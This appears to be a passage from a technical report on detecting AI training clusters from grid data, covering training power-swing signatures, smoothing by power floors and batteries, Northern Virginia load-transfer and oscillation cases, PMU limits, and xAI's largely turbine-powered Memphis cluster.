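Choukse and colleagues published a trace of about 200 seconds from a production job. They plot power as a fraction of the maximum, so the job's size isn't visible, but the draw clearly falls steeply, recovers and falls again. They also calculated the trace's spectrum, which shows how much of the variation repeats at each frequency. Most of the variation is between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), meaning it repeats between once every five seconds and three times a second.

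The trace also has a slower rhythm. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the trace at Stanford University to test a battery system for server racks, and found that the largest dips come about 22 seconds apart. These dips produce a strong peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the main range.

The length of an iteration depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues assume roughly one iteration a second, while *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives 10 to 16 seconds for jobs with published logs. At that length, the power draw would repeat at 0.06 to 0.1 Hz, and any variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz would have to come from events within an iteration. An observer who expects every training job to pulse once a second would therefore miss some of them.

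Within one job, power draw rises and falls at a fairly regular rate, which Kimpson and colleagues describe as a narrow line in the spectrum. The rate drifts a little because one overheated chip or congested cable delays every other chip, and daily temperature changes alter the speed by 1–2%. Observers can't identify a model from this rate, since many combinations of model and hardware would give the same iteration length, but a lasting change would suggest that the operator had changed something about the job.

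### Limits on ramps and frequencies

Utilities can restrict a site's swings in two ways. One is to limit how fast the draw may rise or fall, often along with how far it may move within a short time. The other is to limit how strongly the draw may vary at particular frequencies. In the notation of Jensen and colleagues, if P is the site's power and S(f) is the strength of its variation at frequency f, the rules are

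|dP/dt| ≤ β at all times, and S(f) ≤ α for every frequency f above a cutoff.

The ramp limit β exists because power plants change their output slowly. According to the active-filter study, a large modern gas turbine can ramp at 0.5 MW per second, so it would need 100 seconds to follow a 50 MW swing. A training job can reverse that swing in less than a second. A draft rule from Alberta's grid operator limits how much data centers can change their power draw each second to a set fraction of their contracted capacity.

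Frequency limits are meant to prevent resonance, in which small repeated pushes build up a large movement because they match an object's natural rhythm. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an illustrative band that a utility might protect, which includes the whole range from 0.2 to 3 Hz.

The risk depends on the frequency within that band. Between about 0.1 and 1 Hz, groups of power plants in distant regions can swing against each other, passing power back and forth. A job with iterations of one to ten seconds varies the grid's load at those frequencies. Higher frequencies can damage turbine shafts. A large steam turbine and its generator have several heavy rotors on one long shaft, which twists slightly, like a stiff spring. When electrical load rises, it brakes the generator end while steam keeps driving the turbine end. If the load rises and falls at one of the shaft's natural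 frequencies, the twisting grows with each cycle and can fatigue the metal until it cracks. In 1970 and 1971, an electrical resonance with a long transmission line twice damaged a shaft at the Mohave power plant in Nevada.

Choukse and colleagues estimate that the natural frequencies of turbine shafts are 7 Hz and above, so the main swings of a training job are too slow to excite them directly. But a swing with sharp edges also contains weaker components at multiples of its basic frequency. If a 50 MW swing were a perfect square wave that repeated once a second, the component at 1 Hz would be about 32 MW to either side of the average, and the component at 7 Hz about 4.5 MW. A real job's edges are softer and its timing is less regular, and only part of the variation would reach any one turbine. The risk to shafts is therefore less direct than the risk of swings between regions, but utilities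 take it seriously because a cracked shaft can shut down a power plant for months.

Utilities have been slow to state exact limits. In 2025, Choukse and colleagues asked them to share their specifications openly. In *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026), Gupta and Kekatos still saw an "urgent need" for clear specifications and proposed a way to calculate the limits from the local grid's properties.

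### How inference looks different

Power draw also rises and falls during inference. A server first processes the user's whole prompt at once, in a short burst of high power. It then writes the answer one piece at a time, which takes longer and uses less power because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Wang and colleagues measured both phases in 405 runs on single servers. When requests kept arriving, power rose and fell between the two phases but didn't drop to idle, whereas in training it nearly does at a checkpoint.

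The larger difference is that separate servers don't wait for each other. Suppose 100,000 chips serve users in racks of 72, each rack runs its own copy of the model, and all the chips in a rack swing together by 500 watts. The site then has about 1,390 independent units, and its typical swing is 50/√1,390, or 1.3 MW. A training job on the same chips would swing by 50 MW.

A small inference site is harder to recognize. Wang and colleagues found that a server fell idle between sparse or bursty requests, which widened its power range from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts and made its steepest ramps roughly twenty times steeper. A busy server can therefore draw steadier power than one with few users, and neither necessarily follows users' daily activity as smoothly as a large site does. Irregular requests still should not produce the regular power cycle of a training job.

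### Reinforcement learning

Developers now follow the main phase of training, called pretraining, with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the job adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. This combines inference with training, and the power profile depends on how the operator arranges the two. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured three arrangements at NVIDIA:

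- The same chips take turns, first generating answers and then training on them. The whole cluster changes activity together, so its draw should step up or down at each change.
- Separate groups of chips generate and train, but each group waits for the other. One group's draw rises as the other's falls, so the changes partly cancel.
- Separate groups work at the same time, with training using answers from slightly older versions of the model. This is asynchronous training, and it leaves the fewest moments when everything stops.

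In all three, the timing is less regular than in pretraining because the answers vary in length. When one group waits for the other, a few very long answers can leave most of the generating chips idle, so power would probably fall gradually before training starts. Answers also tend to get longer or shorter as the model learns, which changes the timing over the course of a run.

The Allen Institute for AI used the asynchronous arrangement for its Olmo 3 models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that the generating chips drew about 600 watts each. The training chips averaged 130 to 220 watts, not far above idle, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to the larger reasoning model. From outside,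 such a job would look mostly like a busy inference site, with short bursts from the smaller training load.

So an observer could detect pretraining and still miss much of the reinforcement learning. How much that matters depends on how a company divides its computing between the two. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, the training stages after the shared base model used about 6% as much energy as training the base. Frontier companies probably use a larger share of their computing for reinforcement learning, but they rarely publish the figures.

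### Training with looser synchronization

Developers can also loosen the synchronization of pretraining. A method called DiLoCo divides the chips into "islands", each with a complete copy of the model. Each island runs many iterations between exchanges of its changes with the others. The chips within an island still pause together, but different islands can pause at different times. If 100,000 chips on one site formed ten islands with unrelated timing, the typical swing would fall from 50 MW to about 16 MW. Power would still dip when all the islands stop to exchange changes. These dips would be rarer but could be as deep as before.

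This is only a calculation, and according to Parshall, nobody has published a power measurement of a run of this kind. The islands may also be in different cities, in which case each site would record the full swing of its own chips, but no single meter would record the whole job. To help the grid, Choukse and colleagues recommend less synchronous training, staggered schedules, and more overlap between computing and communication, as long as the model still learns as well.

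### Filling the dips with extra work

An operator that can't change the training method can keep the chips busy during dips in power. Choukse and colleagues tested a program called Firefly, which reads each chip's power every millisecond. When power falls, Firefly starts a second task on the chip, and stops it when training resumes. The two tasks compete for the chip, but the team kept the training slowdown below 5%. Firefly also occupies CPUs that the training job might need, and if the second task crashes, it can crash the training job too. If a cloud company rents the chips to an AI developer, the two have to cooperate to run Firefly.

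The second task wastes electricity unless it does useful work. In the active-filter study, which trained a small model on an older server, using a filler program took 19% more energy than using a battery. We can't predict from one small test how much energy a modern cluster would waste, but the result shows that the waste can be substantial.

NVIDIA's GB200 chips can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a power floor, and the chip burns extra power whenever its work would draw less than that. Other settings limit how fast power rises at the start of a job and falls at the end, and how long the chip stays at the floor after its work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial on-off load and a floor at 65% of the chip's rated power. They then simulated a 90% floor on the production trace, and it raised energy use by 10.5%.

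Even with a floor at 90% of rated power, the draw can still range over at least 20% of rated power, because the chips can briefly exceed their rating by 10%. A utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW would not accept that. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding Firefly or energy storage in such cases. The GB200's smoothing feature also wears out, and each GB200 keeps a lifetime count of its use.

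### Storing energy

Batteries and capacitors avoid most of this waste. They charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot, so the grid supplies close to the average. Capacitors respond fast but hold little energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with 65 joules of storage per chip, in which capacitors fill about half the space. In a test on a rack training a language model, these power supplies lowered the peak draw from the grid by 30% and removed most of the rapid fluctuation.

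Slower swings need more storage. If a chip's power draw drops by 500 watts for 0.3 seconds out of every second, the capacitors would have to absorb 350 watts during each dip to keep the draw from the grid flat. That is 105 joules per dip, which is more than they can hold. For longer gaps, NVIDIA uses methods like those on the GB200. A power cap rises gradually when a job starts, and a "power burner" holds the draw up when work stops and then lowers it at a rate the grid can follow.

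Batteries can handle swings that last many seconds. The Stanford group built a 10 kW prototype that combines a battery with an electrical filter, and its draw from the supply never changed by more than 10% of its rating per second. The parts cost about $3,500. Scaling that up in proportion gives a crude estimate of $35 million for 100 MW of computing. The minimum storage is

energy = (fraction of power that swings × rated power) / ramp limit.

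For 100 MW of equipment whose power draw swings by 80%, with a ramp limit of 10% per second, the minimum storage is 800 megajoules, or about 220 kilowatt-hours. Three electric cars can hold that much energy, but they could not absorb or supply the required power of up to 80 MW. A larger battery also lasts longer because each cycle uses less of its capacity. The prototype's battery holds more than 300 times the minimum for a system of its size.

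Choukse and colleagues favor batteries in each rack, along with power floors and ramp limits on the chips for the start and end of a job. Rack batteries protect both the grid and the equipment inside the building. Large batteries where the site meets the grid, like those xAI uses in Memphis, protect the grid but leave the site's wiring exposed to the power swings.

### What smoothing leaves for an observer

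Operators adopt these methods to protect equipment and satisfy utilities, but smoothing the power swings also removes evidence of training. Choukse and colleagues write that filler may need adjusting when the job changes, so that "the primary power patterns are well hidden". They are concerned with the patterns' effect on grid equipment, but the filler also makes training harder to detect from meter readings.

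If 100,000 chips, all in step, draw 700 watts each for 85% of the time and 200 watts for the rest, their combined demand swings between 70 and 20 megawatts. This simplified example leaves out cooling and the brief peaks above the chips' rating.

| | Lowest draw | Highest draw | Swing | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 20 MW | 70 MW | 50 MW | 62.5 MW |
| Power floor at 90% of rating | 63 MW | 70 MW | 7 MW | 69 MW |
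| Battery with no losses | 62.5 MW | 62.5 MW | 0 MW | 62.5 MW |

The power floor removes 86% of the swing and raises average power by about 10%, close to the increase in the study's simulation. An ideal battery removes the whole swing without changing the average, while a real one would raise the average slightly because it loses some energy. Neither makes the site harder to find from its total consumption. With a power floor, an observer who estimates computation from energy use would overestimate the amount of training by about 10%, because part of the electricity did no useful work.

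Other changes shift that estimate in the opposite direction. Sharma and colleagues ran chips at lower clock speeds during reinforcement learning and saved up to 28% of the chips' energy per unit of training, while throughput fell by less than 2% in most of the settings they report. Smoothing can also affect estimates based on the size of a grid connection. According to NVIDIA, a data center with lower peaks can fit more racks into the same power budget, so its connection could serve more chips than an observer would expect.

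The Stanford filter reduces fast power swings more than slow ones. It lets through at most 1.6% of a variation that repeats once a second, so a 50 MW swing would shrink to 0.8 MW or less, but it can let through about a third of one that repeats every 22 seconds. If the whole cluster stopped for several minutes, nearly the full drop would still reach the grid, though more gradually. An observer might therefore be unable to detect individual iterations but still see long interruptions. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase the signature they look for.

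A flat power profile is weak evidence of any particular use, because pretraining behind batteries, a bitcoin mine and a site that generates training data around the clock could all draw nearly constant power for weeks. Nor is it a sign that an operator has something to hide, since NVIDIA now builds smoothing into its racks. The operator's own records would still show the swings, especially if it follows the advice of Choukse and colleagues. They recommend monitoring power throughout the data center and analyzing its frequencies continuously, so that the operator can slow or disconnect a job before a dangerous oscillation builds up.

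## Northern Virginia and what grid instruments can see

Power swings that remain after smoothing pass through the point of interconnection into the utility's network, where sensors may record them. The best public evidence of what these sensors can detect comes from Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The local utility, Dominion Energy, is in the territory of PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. Dominion doesn't say what its customers' computers do, so the Virginia cases show how well the instruments work on data centers in general, not on known training clusters.

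### From a line fault to backup power

A fault is a short circuit, such as a broken wire touching another. The voltage nearby dips until circuit breakers disconnect the line, which they do within a few hundredths of a second. Many faults clear by themselves, so the breakers then reconnect the line automatically, which engineers call reclosing. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again. After several failed attempts, the breakers leave the line disconnected.

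Data centers protect their servers from these dips with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which contain batteries. According to a manufacturer's presentation at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), if the voltage falls too far, the company's existing units move their whole load to the battery, wait for one second of stable voltage, and return the load to the grid over about ten seconds. Repeated dips can trigger a longer switch to diesel generators, which Bauer (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The servers keep running throughout, but the grid loses the load, an event called a load transfer.

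The first large transfer in Virginia happened on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. Reclosing produced six voltage dips of 42 to 66 milliseconds each, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid on the third dip, according to Power Magazine. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* puts the total at about 1,500 MW. *Data Center Load Loss* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 data center connections at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. The loss of load raised the local voltage by 10 kV, and Dominion's operators switched off nine capacitor banks (equipment that raises voltage) within seven minutes.

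On February 17, 2025, another high-voltage line failed and about 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid again. Fewer details of this event are public, but Dominion told the NERC conference that in its first two transfer events, presumably these two, the load took more than three hours to return. In later events, most of the load returned within 1 to 15 minutes.

The largest transfer PJM has seen was on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents PJM's findings alongside a preliminary timeline from Dominion:

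- **7:56:09 a.m.** A wire pulled out of an overheated connector on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. The breakers opened, reclosed at once and opened again.
- **7:56:25 and 7:56:30.** The breakers at each end of the line reclosed and opened again.
- **7:56:33.** Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW.
- **7:57:25 and 7:57:30.** The last attempts failed, and the line stayed disconnected.
- **7:57:40.** Another 1,099 MW left. According to PJM, the first transfer had pushed the voltage so high that more data centers switched to backup power.
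- **By 7:59:55.** Dominion had disconnected several capacitor banks and switched on two reactors, which lower the voltage.

PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within 30.

Dominion and PJM have the best instruments, but their measurements of the event's size differ by about 8%. Dominion's two losses add up to 4,069 MW, while PJM's total load fell by only 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205. PJM's readings also show the entire fall by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second loss. Some load may have returned between the two losses, or the systems may record changes with different delays.

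The usual figure of 3,800 MW is about 60% of the combined peak demand of the two main groups of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties. A transfer gives a minimum for the data center load in an area, because some sites stay connected, but it doesn't show what the computers were doing.

Such transfers may also become rarer. Dominion now requires large new customers to stay connected through six short voltage dips. ERCOT has proposed that data centers return to 90% of their previous draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering. National rules on voltage dips will take longer, because NERC's first standard for computational loads won't cover them.

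### Estimating a lost load from frequency

An observer without access to utility meters can estimate the size of a large loss of load from the grid's frequency. Most power plants between the Atlantic and the Rocky Mountains belong to one grid, the Eastern Interconnection, and their generators turn in step, normally at a speed that produces 60 Hz. When a load suddenly disappears, the turbines briefly produce more power than the grid uses, and the surplus speeds them up. Automatic controls then reduce the plants' output until the frequency stops rising.

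The estimate is

lost load ≈ β × rise in frequency,

where β is the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by a given amount. The 2024 event provides a value for β. A loss of 1,500 MW raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, according to Bauer's slides on the event. If it started at exactly 60 Hz, β was 1,500/47, or about 32 MW per millihertz (a thousandth of a hertz).

In July 2026 the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. The 2024 value of β gives

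92 × 32 ≈ 2,940 MW.

This estimate is 23% below PJM's total of 3,800 MW but within about 1% of Dominion's first loss. PJM places the peak in the minute beginning at 7:56. If Dominion's clock times are right, the peak therefore came before the second loss, and the estimate is very accurate. But if PJM's load readings are right, β was about 41 that morning and the estimate is poor.

The close match with the first loss may also be luck. The frequency is rarely exactly 60 Hz, and a starting point 0.01 Hz higher or lower would change the estimate by about 320 MW. β also depends on which power plants are running. An outsider with one past event to work from can reasonably expect an error of about a quarter.

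PJM can also check the figure against its meters on the lines to neighboring grids. Its net exports rose by 3,185 MW in 30 seconds as most of the surplus flowed out of its territory.

At 32 to 41 MW per millihertz, the sudden shutdown of a 1 GW cluster would raise the frequency by 24 to 31 millihertz, which an observer could probably notice. A 100 MW cluster would raise it by about 3 millihertz at most, which could easily be lost in normal variation. The method works better in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid. Owens describes drops in load of 400 to 700 MW near an industrial site on the Gulf Coast, with frequencies as high as 60.11 Hz. Even if the largest drop caused the highest frequency, β was only about 6 MW per millihertz, so the same loss moves the frequency at least five times as far in Texas as in the east. However, the Gulf Coast load was not a data center, and an observer could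 not have determined that from the frequency alone.

### Detection from household outlets

Anyone with a suitable sensor can measure the frequency at a wall outlet. Ting Labs, which is neither a utility nor a grid operator, has 1.4 million plug-in sensors that it markets to households for detecting electrical fire hazards. It puts the start of the July 2026 event at 7:56:09, the same second as in Dominion's log.

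McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that day that Ting's chief executive placed the epicenter in Northern Virginia, while the cause was still unknown and Dominion had not commented. The sensors' voltage readings are more useful for locating the event than their frequency readings, because the frequency rose across the whole Eastern Interconnection, while the large voltage changes were mostly in Northern Virginia and Maryland.

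Ting gives the loss as about 3 GW and cites public reports for parts of its account, so the figure may come from PJM's public data rather than the sensors. Still, the frequency calculation needs only one good sensor and a value for β. A private network can therefore give the time, region and approximate size of a multi-gigawatt loss without the utility's help, but only when such a loss occurs, and it can't identify the data centers involved.

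### Why Dominion installed meters at 51 data centers

Dominion had trouble identifying the data centers too. In its presentation at the NERC conference, it described its transmission network as "fully observable" with high-speed sensors, but called these sensors "insufficient to determine individual data center response". The sensors measure lines and transformers at substations, and one substation can supply several data centers. Many sites also have more than one supply line and may switch between them. During some investigations, Dominion struggled to work out which substation had been supplying which building.

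Its engineers couldn't simply divide a substation's loss among its customers either, because two data centers at the same substation responded differently to one event. Some companies' sites also differed from each other even when they experienced similar dips, and some sites stayed connected regardless of their distance from the fault.

Dominion therefore installed power-quality meters at the points of interconnection of 51 data centers, next to the meters it uses for billing. It now requires this monitoring for new customers above 50 MW, on every line that could supply them. (NERC had also raised the threshold in its draft registration rules from 20 MW to 50 MW by August 2026.) The meters let Dominion check whether a site stays connected as required and whether the computer model of the site is accurate.

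The utility that probably has the most experience with data centers could not separate their behavior without a meter at each site, which seriously limits what an outside observer could learn. A gigawatt campus with its own substation would be easier to isolate, because almost everything the sensors there recorded would come from the campus. A 50 MW cluster in a crowded area like Loudoun County would be much harder, and a user who rents part of a building would have no separate trace at the utility's meter.

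### The substation that seemed unstable

In July 2025, Dominion's operators saw the power on a 230 kV line rise and fall by 10 to 15 MW. The swings appeared after a nearby line had gone out of service, and they set off overload alarms. A weakened grid can become unstable, so the operators suspected the outage had caused the swings.

Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center with a rating of 100 MW. Their data came from phasor measurement units (PMUs), time-stamped sensors that report voltage and current tens of times a second. The engineers worked in several steps:

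1. They calculated the spectrum of the power on the line and found a peak at 0.4 Hz (one cycle every 2.5 seconds), with weaker peaks at multiples of that frequency.
2. They compared the swings on nearby lines and loads. One of the data center's two supply connections swung strongly. The other didn't, because the site had temporarily moved its load to the first.
3. They compared the timing of the power and voltage changes, which indicated that the data center was causing the swings and not just reacting to them.
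4. They looked at the whole day. The data center had been cycling at 0.4 Hz before the outage, had paused shortly before it, and then resumed.

The outage forced the site's power through a single line, where the swings became obvious. It had not started them, though the pause made it look that way. Mishra and Pudasaini's team concluded that the swings were load cycling, meaning the data center's own demand was rising and falling in a regular pattern.

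They then looked at about a year of data, starting when the site first took power in June 2024. During the first summer it cycled at 0.7 Hz, a pattern that did not recur. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

This resembles AI training in some ways. Cycles of 1.4 to 5 seconds match the production trace that Choukse and colleagues published, and a change of job could explain a change in frequency. If each chip's draw fell by 500 watts, a swing of 10 to 15 MW would take 20,000 to 30,000 chips in step, a plausible number for a site of this size. The site is a reasonable candidate for a training cluster, but the study doesn't identify the workload, and cooling or power equipment can cycle too.

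### The oscillation at 14.7 Hz

No one has shown that a second Dominion case was related to training. One summer night in 2022, staff at several substations noticed flickering. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues found that the voltage around a group of data centers had been oscillating about 14.7 times a second. The oscillation began after four nearby hydroelectric units had shut down, lasted about two hours, and stopped soon after operators changed the setting of a voltage-control device.

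The PMU data were ambiguous because the utility had stored only 30 reports a second. At that rate, an oscillation at 15.3 Hz looks the same as one at 14.7 Hz. By luck, a fault recorder at one substation had saved six minutes of the original voltage waveform, which confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz.

The oscillation was mainly in reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work, whereas training swings are mainly in the power that computers consume. The data also contained brief voltage dips once a second. After each dip, the local system oscillated at 10 to 11 Hz. As grid conditions changed, these oscillations died away more slowly, until they turned into a sustained oscillation at a higher frequency. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units was the cause.

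The once-a-second dips might have come from a data center's regular work cycle, but the study doesn't establish that. *Dynamic Modeling of Data-Center Power Delivery for Power System Resonance Analysis* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) shows in a model that changes in server load can excite the controls of a site's power equipment. If this happened during a real training job, a utility might notice an oscillation at the frequency of the UPS controls before it noticed the slower training cycle. The utility would then learn more from the oscillation about the site's electrical equipment than about its computing.

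### What PMUs miss

The ambiguity at 14.7 Hz is an example of a more general problem with PMUs. Chatterjee explains the problem in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a slide deck from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

A PMU doesn't transmit the electrical waveform. It estimates the size and timing of the 60 Hz wave and sends the result, typically 30, 60 or 120 times a second. This limits what it can show in two ways:

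- **Reporting rate.** A sensor can't correctly represent anything faster than half its reporting rate. At 30 reports a second the limit is 15 Hz, and a faster oscillation can show up at a false, lower frequency. This is called aliasing.
- **Filtering.** If a load's power swings 20 times a second, the waveform contains extra components at 40 and 80 Hz, which are 20 Hz either side of 60. The PMU filters out components far from 60 Hz to get a clean estimate, so it also removes much of the evidence of the swing.

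The international PMU standard guarantees accuracy only for oscillations up to 2 Hz in one class of device and 5 Hz in the other. Reporting more often raises the first limit but doesn't remove the filter. In a simulated example, a PMU sending 60 reports a second found the correct frequency of a 20 Hz oscillation but showed only a fifth of its size.

ERCOT has seen both problems in the field. During an oscillation at a large load, PMU data showed swings of 15 to 20 MW at 7.5 Hz, while waveform data showed 50 MW at 23 Hz. Aliasing explains the wrong frequency, because a 23 Hz oscillation sampled 30 times per second appears at 7 Hz, close to the reported 7.5. An engineer with only the PMU data would have underestimated the swing by more than half and might have looked for the wrong cause.

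Point-on-wave recorders avoid this by sampling the waveform itself, often thousands of times a second, but they produce much more data. Dominion's fault recorders take 4,800 samples a second, 160 times as many as the 30 reports it stores from a PMU each second. Utilities have usually saved waveforms only after a trigger such as a fault, so they can miss an oscillation that builds up gradually. In the full report, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) treat waveform recorders as a complement to PMUs. One way to reduce the amount of data sent is to analyze the waveform at the substation and transmit only a summary.

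These limits matter less for detecting training than they might seem to. Training iterations usually take between a third of a second and 16 seconds, so the main frequency in the power draw is 3 Hz or below, where PMUs work well. Point-on-wave data would add detail on sharp edges and on how the UPS equipment behaves. But a PMU at the site's own connection would probably be more useful for detecting training than a waveform recorder at a substation the site shares with five other data centers.

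### How an oscillation spreads and how engineers trace it

A training job's swings can produce a forced oscillation, a repeating disturbance that an outside source drives. How far it spreads depends on how strongly the grid responds at that frequency. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, calculate the components of a square-wave load. At h times the basic frequency, the size is

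A = (4P / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|,

where P is half the swing and D is the fraction of time at high power. The effect at another point on the grid is A multiplied by the grid's response at that frequency, which is large near a natural frequency.

If a load swings by 50 MW and spends 85% of its time at high power, the first three components are about 14, 13 and 10 MW. If it split its time evenly between high and low power, the second would be zero. An observer should therefore look for a series of regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum, as in the July 2025 case, not just one.

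Simulations suggest that these swings could travel a long way. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, added seven 1 GW data centers to a simplified model of the western US grid and let a fifth of each site's load fluctuate about once a second. The frequency at some generators swung by about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough, and generators in different zones moved in opposite directions. That swing is more than twice the frequency rise in July 2026, when 3,800 MW of load disappeared. However, the model grid already had unstable natural oscillations before the data centers were added, so the result shows how the mechanism works but is a poor guide to the size of the effect on the real grid.

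Faults at power plants have shown that a forced oscillation can travel across a grid. In 2005, a faulty valve at a plant in Alberta caused power swings of about 20 MW. Their frequency matched a natural frequency of the western grid, and they produced swings of about 200 MW on lines between Oregon and California. In 2019, a faulty control input at a plant in Florida caused an oscillation that operators noticed as far away as New England.

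The Virginia data center had no such effect. Its 10 to 15 MW swings divided among several lines and transformers at the next major substation, and a 700 MW power plant nearby showed no relevant response. The site was small, and the frequency of its swings may not have matched a natural frequency of the grid. CIGRE USNC (2025) lists one oscillation at a computing load in ERCOT and one at a data center in Dominion's area, but gives no evidence that either spread across a region or came from training.

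The Alberta case also shows that the largest swing may be far from the source, so engineers can't rely on it to locate an oscillation. One common method uses the timing of changes in power, voltage and frequency to work out which way the oscillation's energy flows along each line. Engineers then trace that flow back to where it enters the grid. This requires synchronized sensors on enough lines, and it identifies only a connection point, not a particular machine. In the 14.7 Hz case, measurements pointed to two substations in the data center area, and confirming which equipment was responsible took the owner's help.

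### Could a training job be mistaken for something else?

Training would be easiest to recognize by a regular cycle in power consumption that repeats for days, with occasional deep drops when the job saves its progress or fails. Several other sources share some of these features. The comparison below is based partly on field records and partly on how the equipment works.

| Source | What instruments would show | How it differs from training | Main risk of confusion |
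|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Nearly flat demand, with large steps when the operator turns machines on or off | Machines work independently, so there is no shared cycle of a few seconds | A smoothed training job also looks flat |
| Arc furnace | Large, erratic swings in consumed and reactive power, with breaks between batches of steel | Irregular, and causes much more flicker | Poor data that show only the size of the swings |
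| Faulty generator | A regular oscillation, sometimes for hours | The energy enters the grid at a power plant | A cluster with its own turbines on the same site |
| Unstable UPS | A fast oscillation, often in reactive power | Changes with grid conditions, not with the computing schedule | It occurs at data centers, including AI sites |
| Particle accelerator | Regular pulses as its magnets charge and discharge | A known research facility with a known schedule | Similar rhythm if the location is unknown |

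An unsmoothed training job should be easy to tell from a cryptocurrency mine with a meter at the connection. Load transfers to backup power are less helpful because mines also cut their demand during voltage dips, as NERC (2026) describes, and ERCOT has recorded many such events. Mines usually have no backup power, so their machines stop while a data center's keep running, but a grid meter records a sudden loss of load in both cases. How the load returns might help distinguish them, although recovery times in Virginia alone ranged from a minute to several hours.

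Arc furnaces and generators are also fairly easy to rule out once the source has been located, because steelworks and power plants are hard to mistake for data centers. Other computing is the hardest to rule out. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, contrasts AI training centers with regular data centers, whose demand is "relatively constant". The 100 MW site in Virginia shows why an observer can't infer the reverse, that any data center with cycling demand is a training cluster. Its workload is unconfirmed, so its year of data can't show how often that inference would be wrong.

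Smoothing makes the test much harder. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a power floor reduced the swing from 50 MW to 7 MW. The remaining 7 MW is roughly half of what Dominion's engineers traced on a 230 kV line. A meter at the site could still detect it, but a sensor on a busy line might not. The Stanford battery system would leave at most 0.8 MW of a swing that repeats once a second.

A longer recording can partly make up for a weaker signal. If the training rhythm were perfectly steady, detecting a swing one-seventh the size would take about 49 times as much data. But training rhythms drift, and once a recording is much longer than the period over which the rhythm stays regular, the smallest detectable swing shrinks only with the fourth root of the recording's length. Detecting the smaller swing then takes about 2,400 times as much data. If ten minutes were enough for the 50 MW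 swing, the 7 MW swing would need about 17 days, which is still shorter than a 90-day run, and the 0.8 MW swing would need roughly 290 years.

Even a site with a perfectly smooth power draw would reveal its size if it switched to backup power after a fault, because the meter would register the loss of its entire grid load.

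## xAI in Memphis and Southaven, a cluster powered largely by its own turbines

xAI's data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, have often taken only a small part of their electricity from the grid, so a utility's meter misses most of what they use. (xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.) The first cluster, Colossus 1, ran mostly on gas turbines for about eight months. The second, Colossus 2, has no grid supply for its computers at all.

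xAI chose turbines for speed. Utilities had suggested that it would have to wait years for enough grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile from a firm that tracks energy projects. xAI also publicized the sites and put the name "MACROHARD" in giant letters on the roof of Colossus 2. The case therefore shows how much grid data can miss when the owner isn't hiding the cluster, but it doesn't test deliberate concealment.

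### Colossus 1 starts before its substation

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in a former Electrolux appliance factory. The head of the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), told the city council that the project could use up to 150 MW at peak times. That is equivalent to 5% of MLGW's normal summer peak, which the local television station WREG reported as 3,000 MW.

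Data Center Dynamics reported that the site had only 8 MW available. MLGW planned to raise that to 50 MW by August 1. For the full 150 MW, xAI would build a new substation and recover the cost of about $24 million through credits on its bills. MLGW (2024) had also found that a transmission line needed an upgrade first. Because the request was for more than 100 MW, it needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW.

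The Memphis coalition (2024), a group of environmental organizations, urged the board to refuse, pointing out that TVA had said months before xAI's announcement that western Tennessee needed more generation to keep voltages stable. The board approved the 150 MW on November 7, 2024. TVA's chief executive told the meeting that xAI had committed to install batteries and to show that it could reduce its demand on 30 minutes' notice, according to the Kentucky broadcaster LPM (2024).

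Colossus was already running. Musk said it came online over the Labor Day weekend in early September, Michigan Public (2024) reported, though some accounts say July, perhaps because the first servers started then. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) found that the first 150 MW was still not connected and that xAI was using temporary generators. Until the new substation entered service on May 1, 2025, the grid could supply 8 to 50 MW, depending on whether MLGW had finished the interim upgrade. Over the same period, the site grew from 100,000 chips to about 200,000.

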